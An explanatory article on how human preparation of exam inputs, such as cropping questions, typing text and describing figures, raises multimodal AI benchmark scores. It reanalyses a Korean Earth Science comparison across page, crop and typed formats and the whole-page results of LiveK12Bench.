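# How human preparation of test inputs inflates AI exam scores, and how whole-page image tests measure performance without it

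## What is done to a test before a model sees it?

Companies and researchers often test AI models on human exams, such as university entrance papers, medical licensing tests and maths contests. They usually turn the exam into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, to compare one model with another. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, could in principle take a scan of the unaltered exam paper, but people tend to work on the paper first. They cut out each question, type its text, crop its figures or describe them in words, and drop the questions that don't fit. All of this is human preparation, meaning work that people do on a test's input before the model receives it.

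Software now does some of this preparation. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns text in an image into machine-readable characters, and a person who runs a page through OCR and corrects the result has prepared it as much as a typist would have. The score depends on how much of a student's job is left for the model.

### What a student does with the page

In 2022 more than 900,000 Japanese ninth-graders took a national assessment that included a science question about air pressure. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the page. On it are a weather map with isobars (lines joining places of equal pressure), an instrument readout, and speech balloons in which pupils discuss why the two differ. The pressure at a place called P is 1016 hectopascals on the map but 916 on the instrument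 there. In one balloon a pupil explains that mapmakers convert every reading to its value at sea level, and in another a pupil adds that P lies high up. The student then completes a sentence about the column of air above P by choosing from a short list of options, one of which is that the column gets shorter.

To earn the mark, the student does five things:

1. Find the question on the page and see where it begins and ends.
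2. Join its text to the right figure, here the weather map and the reading at P.
3. Read both, which means the print, the balloons in a sensible order and the lines on the map.
4. Solve the problem: less air lies above a high place, so the pressure there is lower.
5. Record the answer where the marker will look for it.

Only solving the problem requires physics. The other steps take a ninth-grader little effort, but they can be harder for a machine than the physics. Takami and colleagues note that such a layout helps students by repeating information and giving context, but causes trouble for software. OCR misreads vertical Japanese text, uneven panels are hard to separate, and software has to match each label near a drawing to the thing it labels.

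People can do nearly all of a model's work on a test except solving the questions. If they extract a question, the model doesn't have to find it. If they type out the text, the model doesn't have to read the print, and if they crop a figure and file it with its question, the model doesn't have to match the two. They can also replace a diagram, graph or photograph with a written account, called a figure description, so that the model never looks at the figure. A helpful description may also supply a bit of the solution. Leaving material out has a different effect, since the model may then lack something a student has, or skip a question a student has to face.

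### Three input formats

Most exam tests of multimodal models use one of three formats. With typed-question input, the model gets the question's text as characters and any figure as a separate cropped image. Papers call this "standard", "text-image" or "optimized" input. A single-question image shows one whole question, including its text and any figure. With whole-page image-only input, the model gets uncropped images of exam pages and no typed question text, except sometimes the number of the question to answer.

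| Step | Typed question | Single-question image | Whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the question | People | People | Model |
| Join text to figure | People | Mostly people | Model |
| Read the print | People | Model | Model |
| Read the figure | Model, unless people describe it | Model | Model |
| Solve | Model | Model | Model |
| Record the answer | Model, in a form a script can read | The same | The same |

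"People" in the table includes people who use software and check its output.

*LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists "Human Intervention" among the faults of existing exam tests and uses formulas to show how typed questions differ from whole-page ones. A typed question with a figure has the form *A* = *f*(*T*, *V*), where *f* is the model, *T* the text of the question, *V* its cropped images and *A* the answer. A whole-page question has the form *A* = *f*(*V*pages, *idx*), where the only inputs are page images and a question number. In the second form, the model gets no typed text, and there is no guarantee that every image belongs to the question.

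Papers use the term "image-only" for different kinds of test input. In *EuraGovExam* (2026), a benchmark of civil-service exams, the "image-only" setting allows no typed question text, OCR output, calculator or search, and gives the model one fixed instruction about the form of the answer. But each image holds a single question, so the question has already been isolated before the model sees it. Wang and colleagues use the same term for images of whole pages, where the model has to find the question itself.

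### How researchers prepare exam papers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is dated, but it shows several kinds of preparation. The company took past papers and commercial practice exams and put each multiple-choice question as text into a template, after a few worked examples. If a question had a picture, the prompt for the multimodal version of GPT-4 included it. For a text-only model, the company replaced the picture with a tag and a meaningless file name, and treated the resulting score as a lower bound. For free-response questions, and for the whole of one biology olympiad paper, the testers transcribed images and diagrams into words "as objectively as possible", so even the model with vision never received the originals.

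Because people had to grade the free-response answers, the pictures in those questions were put into words so that one set of answers could be used for GPT-4 both with and without vision. This makes the results easy to misread. OpenAI concluded that vision had "relatively little effect" across most exams, but the free-response sections could not show any effect, because both versions share the same answers. That is also why both versions score 87 out of 150 on the biology olympiad.

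When a test's pictures were kept as images, GPT-4's scores with and without vision sometimes differed widely. On the quantitative part of the GRE, the American test for graduate school, it scored 163 with vision and 157 without. By the conversion formula in OpenAI's report, those scores correspond to 33 and 27 right answers out of 40. On the AMC 10, a maths contest, the version without vision scored higher, 36 points to 30, but that is a difference of only one question.

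Later teams have tried to automate the preparation, but several ended up doing it by hand. For *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges, PDF parsing tools proved inadequate, so people drew a box around each question in 24 exam papers, producing 1,476 single-question images. An extraction tool also proved inadequate for *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025), so the researchers transcribed the text and took screenshots of the figures themselves. This produced 473 typed questions, each with one image and four options. A chemistry student has to work out which figure goes with which question, but the models were given only the matching figure.

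*Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses non-verbal reasoning questions from Zambian and Indian exams for children at the end of primary school. The team opened the papers in an ordinary PDF viewer and cropped each question by hand, keeping figures and options together. They deliberately kept processing minimal, with no sharpening or redrawing, and left in any print inside the crop. A pedagogy expert made minor edits, such as removing instructions on how to fill in the answer booklet. Three people then answered every question. The team dropped 34 questions that lacked a majority answer or that at least two of the three declined to answer, and ten more with serious faults, nine of which had corrupted or incorrect images. That left 701 questions.

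Matching text to figures takes more work in the Korean medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a 67-year-old man with a sudden, violent headache and asks for the diagnosis from a brain scan. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract the text and images from the official PDFs. The software matched the number printed near each picture to the number in the question, and people checked every match and corrected the wrong ones. When a question had several images, the model received them in exam order. *KorMedMCQA-V* contains 1,534 questions with 2,043 images and excludes "R-type" questions, which offer eight to ten options and tell the candidate how many to select.

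Takami and colleagues went further and rebuilt the Japanese papers by hand in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple layout marks, keeping the text in its reading order. They converted formulas to LaTeX, the usual notation for typeset mathematics, and saved each figure as a separate file, with a link where it had stood on the page. At test time the model received all the images of an item in one prompt, "in normalized reading order". On a page like the one about air pressure, this settles which pictures belong to the question and in what order to take them, both of which a student has to work out alone.

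In the newest pipelines, other AI models do most of the preparation. *JFinBench* (2026), which draws on Japanese financial certification exams, uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to transcribe high-resolution images of the pages. A coding agent, Claude Code, then writes a separate program for each exam that splits the transcript into questions, attaches the options and answer keys, crops the figures and strips out page headers. A person checks every item and sends corrections back to the agent. This is presumably much faster than typing, but the model under test still receives questions that have already been found, read and put together.

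### Which way each step pushes the score

Much of this help should raise scores, because a model cannot lose marks on a step it never performs. This reasoning does not establish how large the effect is, and any kind of preparation can also be done badly.

**Extracting and cropping.** Cropping a question out of its page raises the score because the model no longer has to find the question among its neighbours. A careless crop can lower the score by cutting off a graph's legend or a passage shared by several questions. The people who drew the crop boxes for *mmJEE-Eval* paid particular attention to whether each image was complete.

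Cleaning up the images would probably raise scores further, above what a model would get on the pages used in a classroom. Huti and colleagues left the photocopying flaws in and graded how bad they were. Mean accuracy across models was 38% on clean questions and about 30% on those with clear visual noise, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The clean and flawed pages contain different questions, so some of that gap may come from their content.

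**Typing.** Careful typing raises the score because the model doesn't have to read small print and formulas from the page. Careless typing, or automatic extraction that nobody checks, lowers it. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave three AI tools the PDFs of South Korea's university entrance exam. According to Claude Opus 5.5, the formulas arrived as garbled text, so it converted the pages into images and worked from those. It answered all 74 questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity left two blank, one with a chart and one with a function graph, and reported that it could not reliably recover the visual information from the PDFs. A model given a PDF may therefore receive extracted text instead of the page itself, and can lose marks for reasons unrelated to maths.

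**Joining text to figures.** Matching figures to questions by hand biases scores upward when the match is right. A wrong match could make a question unanswerable, so the manual check on the Korean medical questions matters. Takami and colleagues also warn that cutting a page into units and normalising its order may add noise or drop fine visual detail.

**Describing.** Replacing an image with a written description usually helps a model, partly because whoever writes the description decides what in the picture is worth mentioning. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, gives every model captions in place of images, and the captions were made with the full question in view. Just naming what a picture shows can raise scores substantially. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), which concerns long factual answers rather than exams,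 nearly every model gained 10 to 20 points when text naming the subject replaced the image. However, a poor description can omit the detail needed to answer the question.

**Leaving out a figure but keeping its question** is the clearest case of a step that lowers the score. On the AP Statistics exam, OpenAI found that the model often failed by replying that no graph had been provided and the problem therefore had no answer. Such failures reflect the test set-up and are very weak evidence of the model's ability in statistics.

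Removing the images affects some subjects more than others, though. Takami and colleagues tested nine models with and without the images. On the eleven multiple-choice science questions, average accuracy was 65% with images (64 of 99 answers correct) and 54% without (53 of 99). In Japanese language, the models did slightly better without the images, but the difference was only two answers across five questions and nine models, which is too small to support a conclusion.

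*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger trial, which gave five models 4,751 questions with the images removed. On 46% of the questions, at least one model still answered correctly. Some of that is luck, because well over half of the questions were multiple-choice or yes/no, and five independent guessers facing four options would produce at least one right answer about three times in four. But many questions evidently contain enough information in their text for a model to answer them, and a missing figure makes little difference on those questions.

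**Leaving out whole questions** can raise or lower a score, depending on the questions and the model. The effect can be measured on the Korean medical exam, because an earlier benchmark covered only its text questions and Choi and colleagues recombined them with the image questions. In the combined set for 2022, 147 of 281 questions had images. The 51 models averaged 59.0% on the text questions and 56.9% on all questions, so dropping the image questions raises the average by about two points. In 2023 the difference was about one point.

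Individual models differed widely from the average. One small model did nine points better on the 2022 image questions than on the text questions, while another did 16 points worse. The exam's overall pass mark is 60%, and each session has its own minimum. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, scored 64.4% on the 2022 text questions but 58.1% on text and image questions combined. Testing it on text alone would therefore have put it above the overall pass mark instead of below.

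Excluding the R-type questions probably raises scores as well, at least for weak models. Blind guessing gets 20% when there are five options and one right answer. With eight options and two right answers, there are 28 possible pairs, so a guess succeeds less than 4% of the time. In the Brazilian case, *BLUEX v2* removed 39 of 919 subquestions because the official answer contained an image, which the tested models could not produce. Human candidates have to attempt those subquestions. Huti and colleagues' decision to drop 34 questions is more defensible, because three adults could not agree on the answers and so nobody could mark them fairly, but the children who took the exam still faced those questions.

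Sometimes preparation leaves out part of a question. In the Japanese test, the multiple-choice prompt did not include the full text of the options by default. Takami and colleagues did this to keep prompts short and encourage the model to use the images. If the options appeared in neither the question text nor an image, the model had to pick a label with no information about what it stood for, which can only lower its score.

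**Recording the answer.** A student can lose marks by filling in the wrong row of the answer sheet, whereas a model usually prints a letter that a script then extracts. The people who write the script decide how far an answer may depart from the required format, and Choi and colleagues accepted small departures. In pilot runs of the Japanese test, GPT-5 sometimes returned an empty or overlong reply, so Takami and colleagues added a stricter instruction to its prompt only. That seems sensible if the aim is to find out whether GPT-5 knows the science, but a pupil who hands in a blank sheet gets no such help.

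A single published score may contain several of these effects, which do not cancel out neatly. In the text-only GPT-4 results, typed questions raise the score, missing figures lower it, and transcribed diagrams probably raise it, so nobody can work out the net bias from the final score.

### What people hear in an exam score

An AI's exam score may measure only how well the model solves the questions, because people may have already found the questions on the page and described the graphs for it. A pupil's score covers everything from reading the printed page to filling in the answer sheet, since exam conditions require her to do it all herself. People hear "The AI scored 90 on this exam" and assume the model did the same task.

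How individual readers take such a sentence is partly guesswork, but the people who publish the scores invite the broad reading, mostly by comparing the model with human candidates. OpenAI gave a percentile among human test-takers for most of its exams, and the table's caption refers to simulating "the conditions and scoring of the real exam". The scoring may well have been close, but the conditions differed because the human candidates did not have the diagrams turned into prose for them.

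News reports give even less detail. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that LifePrompt, a Tokyo company, gave the chatbot Japan's common university entrance exam and measured 97% accuracy over 15 subjects. The headline doesn't show whether ChatGPT worked from the exam pages or from typed questions.

In *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) tested eight models on the gaokao, the national college entrance exam. It published their scores on the day Guangdong province released its candidates' results. Two models reached 708 points in the physics track, and the newspaper placed them among the top candidates whose exact results the province withholds. The newspaper said that it took its questions from versions circulating online, which it had checked against each other, and that these might not fully match the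 real paper. It had no complete Guangdong paper for geography, which counts towards the history track, so it used one from Shandong.

According to the Korean headline, AI aced "all English, math CSAT questions", but Jung writes in the article that the English test covered only the 28 reading questions, not the listening part. Jung also writes that the exercise was not a controlled ranking because settings and tool use differed between models.

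## How much do scores change when one exam is given as pages, as crops and as typed text?

To measure how much preparation adds to a score, researchers need to give the same model the same questions in different input formats. Ga and Chang (2025), in *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, compared three formats using the Earth Science I exam from the November 2024 College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), South Korea's university entrance exam.

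The exam has 20 questions, each with five options and worth two or three points, for a total of 50 points. It relies heavily on maps, graphs and diagrams. In one question, two graphs show the temperature and salinity of seawater in August, November and February. The student has to work out how these affect the water's density, judge three statements, and choose the option that lists exactly the true ones. A student who judges only two of the statements correctly can get no points.

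### One exam in three formats

For the whole-page format, Ga and Chang converted the exam's four pages into lossless images at 300 dots per inch, each about 3,500 by 5,000 pixels. They gave the model one page at a time, with five questions to a page on average.

For the single-question format, the researchers cut out each question in Adobe Photoshop, producing crops that averaged 2,200 by 1,400 pixels. For the typed format, they typed the text by hand, including Greek letters, special symbols and option numbers, and supplied each figure as a separate image file.

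The prompt was the same for every format and asked the model to output the problem exactly as text, give the correct answer and explain how to solve it. The transcriptions are useful because they show what the model read, but the request is much more work when the input is a page. The model then has to transcribe about five questions and answer and explain them all, whereas it only has to copy the text when the input is typed.

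*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which compares ways of giving models text as an image, tests "extract the text, then solve" separately from supplying the image alone. Ga and Chang always asked the models to extract the text when testing pages and crops, so their results don't show how the models would have done without that request.

The three models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, in versions available in May 2025. The table shows each model's share of the 50 points, with its number of correct answers in brackets.

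| Model | Whole pages | Crops | Typed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% (6) | 56% (12) | 68% (14) |
| GPT-4o | 14% (3) | 16% (3) | 22% (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% (2) | 18% (4) | 20% (5) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68% on typed text that people had prepared and 28% on the exam pages as a candidate sees them. Someone who published only the typed-text score would have reported well over twice what the model scored on the pages.

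The other two models stayed near the 20% expected from guessing in every format. GPT-4o got three questions right both times, but its score rose from 14% to 16% because the three it got right from the crops were worth one point more in total.

Ga and Chang describe the page scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as worse than random. Both scores are below the average for guessing, but someone who guesses on 20 such questions gets two or fewer right about one time in five, so even Flash's score could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's page score could also easily be chance, since a guesser gets six or more right about one time in five. Its crop score of 12 is very unlikely to be chance, since a guesser would get 12 or more right about once in 10,000 attempts.

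### Misreading the questions

In some of the failures on whole-page images, the model went wrong before it applied any earth science. GPT-4o thought question 5, about the spectra of galaxies, was about the spectrum of a meteorite, so the rest of its reasoning was irrelevant.

Gemini 2.5 Flash misread question 3, which is about the melting curve of rock and the formation of magma, as a question about rock salt. Its version of the text included the made-up terms "fluidal rock salt" and "double salt". The usual Korean words for rock (암석) and rock salt (암염) differ by one character, so misreading that character may have caused the error. The model then explained, plausibly, that rock salt can melt as the temperature rises, and it picked the correct option. Question 3 therefore counts as one of only two that Flash got right from the pages, even though it had misread the question.

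Cropping the page or typing out the text sometimes changed the mistake without correcting the answer. GPT-4o got question 5 wrong in all three formats. Given the crop, it misread the lines in the two spectra. Given typed text and separate figures, it recognised the features of both spectra but matched them to the wrong kinds of galaxy. A zero on this question could therefore mean that the model failed to read the page, read the figure or apply the astronomy.

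### Splitting the gap

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on pages and typed questions differ by 40 percentage points. The crop score divides this gap in two:

- From page to crop, the score rises by 28 points. People have now found the question and put its text and figures together in one image.
- From crop to typed question, it rises by another 12 points. People have now read the print as well, and separated the figures from it.

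By this measure, cropping accounts for about 70% of the gap and typing for 30%. The split is similar when counted in questions, with six more right answers after cropping and another two after typing.

Ga and Chang conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with the pages mainly because of their layout and the need to separate the questions, since its scientific reasoning was good enough for a much higher score when each question was shown alone. That is reasonable, but cropping changes more than the layout. It also reduces each request from about five questions to one, and it may keep the software from shrinking the image until small print is hard to read. The 28-point difference is the combined effect of all these changes.

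The same calculation is of little use for the other models, because both scored close to guessing throughout and their results could easily be noise. GPT-4o's eight-point gap splits into two points for cropping and six for typing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12-point gap splits into ten for cropping and two for typing.

### Could the gap be luck?

With only 20 questions, a few lucky answers can change a score a lot. Ga and Chang publish every model's answer to every question, so readers can check how often the format changed the result. The standard tool is McNemar's test, which compares two sets of right and wrong answers to the same questions.

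The test ignores questions that had the same outcome in both formats, because they don't favour either one. Gemini 2.5 Pro got five questions right in both formats (1, 2, 4, 5 and 15) and five wrong in both (6, 8, 9, 13 and 18). Of the other ten, it got question 17 right only from the page and nine right only from typed text (3, 7, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 19 and 20).

If the format made no difference, each of those ten questions would be equally likely to favour the page or the typed version, like a coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways. One of these has no heads and ten have exactly one head, so 11 are at least as uneven as the actual result. Another 11 have no tails or exactly one, so the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 22 in 1,024, or about 0.02. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.05 as reasonable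 evidence of a real difference.

The same method gives these results for all three pairs of formats:

| Formats compared | Right only in the first | Right only in the second | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and typed | 1 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Page and crop | 1 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Crop and typed | 3 | 5 | 0.73 |

There is fair evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on pages than on typed questions, and weaker evidence that cropping alone helped. There is no real evidence here that typing helped once the questions had been cropped, but the test is too small to rule it out. It uses only eight questions, and all eight would have to favour the same format for the p-value to fall below 0.05. The 70–30 split is the best estimate from these data, but a very rough one.

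Even the 0.02 deserves some caution. Making three comparisons makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, and the simplest correction, multiplying by three, raises it to about 0.06. The coin-toss reasoning also depends on the questions being independent, but the model answered several questions from each page in the same request, so misreading one page could lose it several marks. Something like this may have happened, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got all nine questions from 6 to 14 wrong from the pages but four of them right from the crops.

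Page and typed scores don't differ significantly for the two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (p = 0.45) and GPT-4o (p = 0.69).

Individual answers also changed more than the totals did. Typing the questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's count of correct answers by only two, because it gained five and lost three. It answered question 4 correctly from the page, wrongly from the crop and correctly again when typed. Ga and Chang left settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, at their defaults and report one answer per question in each format. Repeating the test in the same format might also have changed several answers, and without repeats nobody can separate that variation from the effect of the format.

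All three models failed questions 4, 9, 13 and 19 when working from crops, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got questions 4 and 19 right from typed text. This weakens Ga and Chang's conclusion, based on those four failures, that current models fail at some kinds of advanced reasoning whatever the input format. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only questions 9 and 13 fit that claim.

### The errors that typing left behind

With typed input, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave 15 wrong answers each and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave six, 36 in total. Ga and Chang sorted these errors by cause, and when an answer had two causes, they counted each as half an error.

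Perception errors were the largest group, at 15.5 of the 36, or 43%. Nine were misread values or trends, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the tilt of the Earth's axis on a graph. The other 6.5 were failures to understand the rules of a diagram, such as one showing how the wind changes direction as a typhoon passes. Even when the text is typed, the model still has to interpret the figures, which is a large part of this exam.

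Reasoning errors made up 25%. In question 17, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that component A of the universe was dark energy instead of working this out from a table. Another 17% involved false or unfounded knowledge. GPT-4o explained an extinction at the end of the Ordovician period by citing fusulinids, sea creatures that died out much later, at the end of the Permian. The remaining 15% were errors in applying a concept. GPT-4o correctly calculated that one wavelength was half another, but failed to conclude that the second was twice the first.

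These percentages are only a rough guide. Thirty of the 36 errors come from models that scored about as well as guessing would, and a model's explanation for what may have been a guess probably doesn't show why the answer was wrong. Gemini, one of the systems under test, drafted the classification scheme, which the researchers then revised. A colleague reviewed the result, but Ga and Chang give no rate of agreement.

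The table of explanations for Gemini 2.5 Flash also seems to be off by one row. From question 12 onwards, most entries describe the next question that the model got wrong. For instance, the typhoon diagram appears under question 12, but under question 13 in the other two models' tables. As a result, question 12 seems to have no explanation of its own and question 20 has two.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model that did well enough for its errors to be informative, and four of its six count as perception errors. Ga and Chang think these six errors mark the limits of AI's scientific reasoning. But the model had earlier answered three of the six questions (8, 17 and 18) correctly from the crops, so those three can't have been beyond its abilities unless the earlier answers were lucky.

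### Do newer models show the same gap?

Companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones, and nobody appears to have repeated the full three-format comparison on the newer models. The closest replication compares only crops and typed text. Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on the 46 maths questions from November 2025 in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*. They typed and cropped the questions within two hours of the exam's release, so that no model could have seen them in training. Models that accept images received each question in three formats: typed text without figures, typed text with separate figures, and a single crop.

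Pyeon and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that text "consistently outperformed" images. The GPT-5, Claude and Grok families did worse with crops than with typed text, and the Claude models' scores fell sharply. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did better with crops. Even within the GPT-5 family, GPT-5 Codex got a perfect score from crops when the instructions were in Korean.

The Gemini result fits the Earth Science data quite well, since there too Gemini 2.5 Pro did not clearly score higher on typed questions than on cropped images. The subject also matters, as only eight of the 46 maths questions had a figure, and GPT-5 Codex got full marks from typed text with every figure left out. Pyeon and colleagues describe the single-question image as mirroring actual test conditions, but they tested no whole pages, so their study can't show how cropping affects scores.

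*Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) compares page images, also at 300 dots per inch, with OCR text for newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its questions are about documents, some of them very long, but each request could include at most 50 page images. The models therefore never saw the later pages of longer documents, and accuracy with images was higher on the documents that fitted. A four-page exam would not run into this limit.

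The best models now get full marks on the CSAT when the questions are typed. *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은* (이, 2026) reports on an unofficial test of the November 2026 exam by a developer at Soonchunhyang University, who entered the questions as text and attached the figures as images. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 450 out of 450 without search or a calculator. The total includes the average score across 17 "inquiry" subjects, including Earth Science I, so both models must have had a perfect score in each of them.

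Weaker models still lost marks in those subjects. K-Exaone 2.5, from the Korean company LG, got full marks in maths and 98 in Korean but 70.7 out of 100 in the inquiry group. 이 notes that some of the models differed in whether they accepted images, which could explain part of such a loss.

Any gap for the top models would now have to appear as marks lost on the pages. Jung's test with PDFs of the same year's exam comes closest to checking this. Claude Opus 5.5 lost no marks in English reading or maths. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English reading questions right but only 32 of the 46 in maths. It got two wrong and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Jung did not give it the same questions as typed text, so nobody knows how many of those 14 it would have answered correctly with prepared input.

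## How does a whole-page, image-only test work, and what has it found?

Ga and Chang's exam has only 20 questions. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Tencent and Zhejiang University released LiveK12Bench, the largest test that gives models whole exam pages. It contains 2,114 mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology questions from 200 Chinese high-school exam papers from that year. But the team published whole-page results for only 200 of the questions, and its estimate of how much whole pages lower scores comes from a faulty comparison.

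### From exam papers to a question bank

To build the benchmark, the team ran the papers through OCR software and had a language model split the output into questions. They told the model to copy text and formulas unchanged and to list each question's type, points, answer, worked solution and figures. The model skipped questions without a solution because the graders need one to mark against. People then checked the results.

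All of this is the usual kind of preparation, and most of LiveK12Bench's published scores come from questions prepared this way. Readers can easily miss this because Wang and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of "a full exam paper, end-to-end".

They give the total as 2,124 in one place. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, has about 4,230 rows, which fits 2,114 questions, each in Chinese and English.

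The team used new exam papers so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and it plans to keep adding more. As a check, it tested five models on 358 questions from around June 2025. All five had higher exam scores on these older questions, by 3 to 7 points out of 100 on average. Memorisation would explain this, but the older papers may have been easier.

### Three input modes

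The public code can present a question in three ways. By default, it supplies the question as typed text. "Photo" mode supplies a screenshot of a single question rather than a photograph. "Exam" mode supplies screenshots of exam pages and asks the model to answer one question at a time.

In exam mode, the whole-page test, the model is given only images of the exam pages and a question number, written as *A* = *f*(*V*pages, *idx*). To answer question 14, for example, the model has to find that number in the pages and work out where the question ends, which may be on the next page.

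The model still gets some help. The prompt specifies which question to answer and how to mark the final answer, for example by putting the letter of the chosen option in a box. Because each request covers a single question, the model never has to keep its place in the paper or divide its time between questions. Ga and Chang gave no question number, but they supplied one page at a time and asked for answers to every question on it, so their models never had to search a whole paper either.

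A panel of AI models marks the answers. Each grader gets the typed question, the official solution and the tested model's answer, so a perfect solution to question 13 earns no marks if the model was asked to solve question 14.

It is less clear whether people also choose the relevant pages for the model. *V*pages could stand for the whole paper or only the pages that contain the question. Wang and colleagues describe the input in exam mode as "full-paper screenshots + per-question instructions", which suggests the model gets every page and has to find the right one.

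If people chose the pages, they would be doing part of the search for the model. *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, which tests questions about long documents, measures the difference this makes by giving models only the pages with the evidence in one condition and the full document in another.

The published dataset's listed fields include each question's text and figures but no page images, so nobody can repeat the whole-page test from the download alone.

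### The Complex Layout Set

The published page results all come from the benchmark's Complex Layout Set. For this set, the team picked 50 questions from each of the four subjects whose layout is hard to follow. Some run across pages, and others have figures far from the text. One chemistry question shows four pieces of apparatus, and each answer option is about a different one. Scores on this set therefore probably understate how models would do on typical pages.

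One physics question in the set includes a graph of a car's displacement divided by time (*x*/*t*) against time. GPT-5 correctly worked out from the graph that the car started from rest and accelerated at 10 m/s². The car therefore travels ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 metres in two seconds, so the right answer is option D.

But GPT-5 added another 10 metres without any basis and got 30. It then chose option B because of the "annotations on the velocity-time graph", although the graph in the question does not show velocity. It may have used a figure from a neighbouring question or misdescribed the right one, but the published answer doesn't show which.

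### Scores on whole pages

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models and reported page results for 11. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, along with the typed-question score the team used for comparison.

| Model | Typed questions | Whole pages | Published drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 | 60.0 | 28.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 59.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 82.5 | 56.0 | 26.5 |
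| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.7 | 55.5 | 27.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 | 55.0 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2 | 55.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.6 | 53.6 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 50.4 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.9 | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0 | 42.9 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 5.5 | 29.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro did best, answering 120 of the 200 questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 11 correctly. It was already old, and it is the only one of these models that does not reason at length before answering.

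With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the six models between 55% and 60% are roughly level. Three of them (Kimi and two versions of Qwen) are Chinese, which may help because the exam papers are also Chinese.

### Were the typed and whole-page questions the same?

The drops in the table almost certainly did not come from a matched comparison, in which the same model answers the same questions in two formats, so they may not show the effect of whole pages alone.

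All 12 typed scores, including the one for the model without a page result, match, to the decimal place, the same models' scores on the benchmark's mathematics questions. Only a quarter of the Complex Layout Set is mathematics. The typed scores also can't have come from the set's 200 questions, because accuracy on 200 questions moves in steps of half a point, so a model could score 88.0% or 88.5% but not 88.3%.

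The published drops therefore reflect differences in input format and subject mix, as well as the selection of questions with awkward layouts. Most of the models did better in mathematics than in physics or chemistry, so using mathematics as the baseline tends to make the drop look bigger.

The team's other results allow a rough correction for the mix of subjects. Averaged over all four subjects, accuracy on typed input was about 86% for Gemini 3 Pro and 83% for Claude Opus 4.6, which reduces their drops to 26 and 28 points. Excluding three models whose page scores are doubtful, for reasons explained below, the average drop for the other eight falls from 30 points to 27.

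Correcting for the choice of questions is harder. Questions with several figures and parts may be difficult in any format, so the models might have done worse than usual on the Complex Layout Set even with typed input.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on a set of apparently typed questions chosen for their long chains of reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 74.5% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 71.4%. If typed versions of the Complex Layout questions were equally hard, the same eight models' scores would drop by about 17 points on average.

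That is not a firm lower limit, since nobody knows how hard the layout questions are when typed. But all eight models scored at least 11 points lower on the pages than on the questions chosen for long reasoning. For difficulty alone to explain this, the layout questions would have to be harder than the long-reasoning ones. More likely, the models do lose many marks because they have to read whole pages, but fewer than the published figures suggest. Typed scores on the same 200 questions would show how many, but the team does not appear to have published any.

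### Two different scores for GPT-5

The paper gives two page scores for GPT-5 on the same questions, 50.4% in the main comparison and 38% in the fuller results at the end. GPT-5 mini's scores in those two places also differ, at 42.9% and 30.5%. The gap is exactly 12.4 points for both models, so two unrelated typing errors are unlikely.

The lower scores are more believable. On 200 questions, 38% is 76 right answers and 30.5% is 61, but 50.4% would be 100.8 and 42.9% would be 85.8, which is impossible unless the team left some questions out of the count.

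The lower scores also fit better with another of the team's measures, an accuracy score adjusted to give short correct answers slightly more credit and long ones slightly less. GPT-5's adjusted score on the pages is 37.5%. On every other set of questions, its adjusted and plain scores differ by less than two points.

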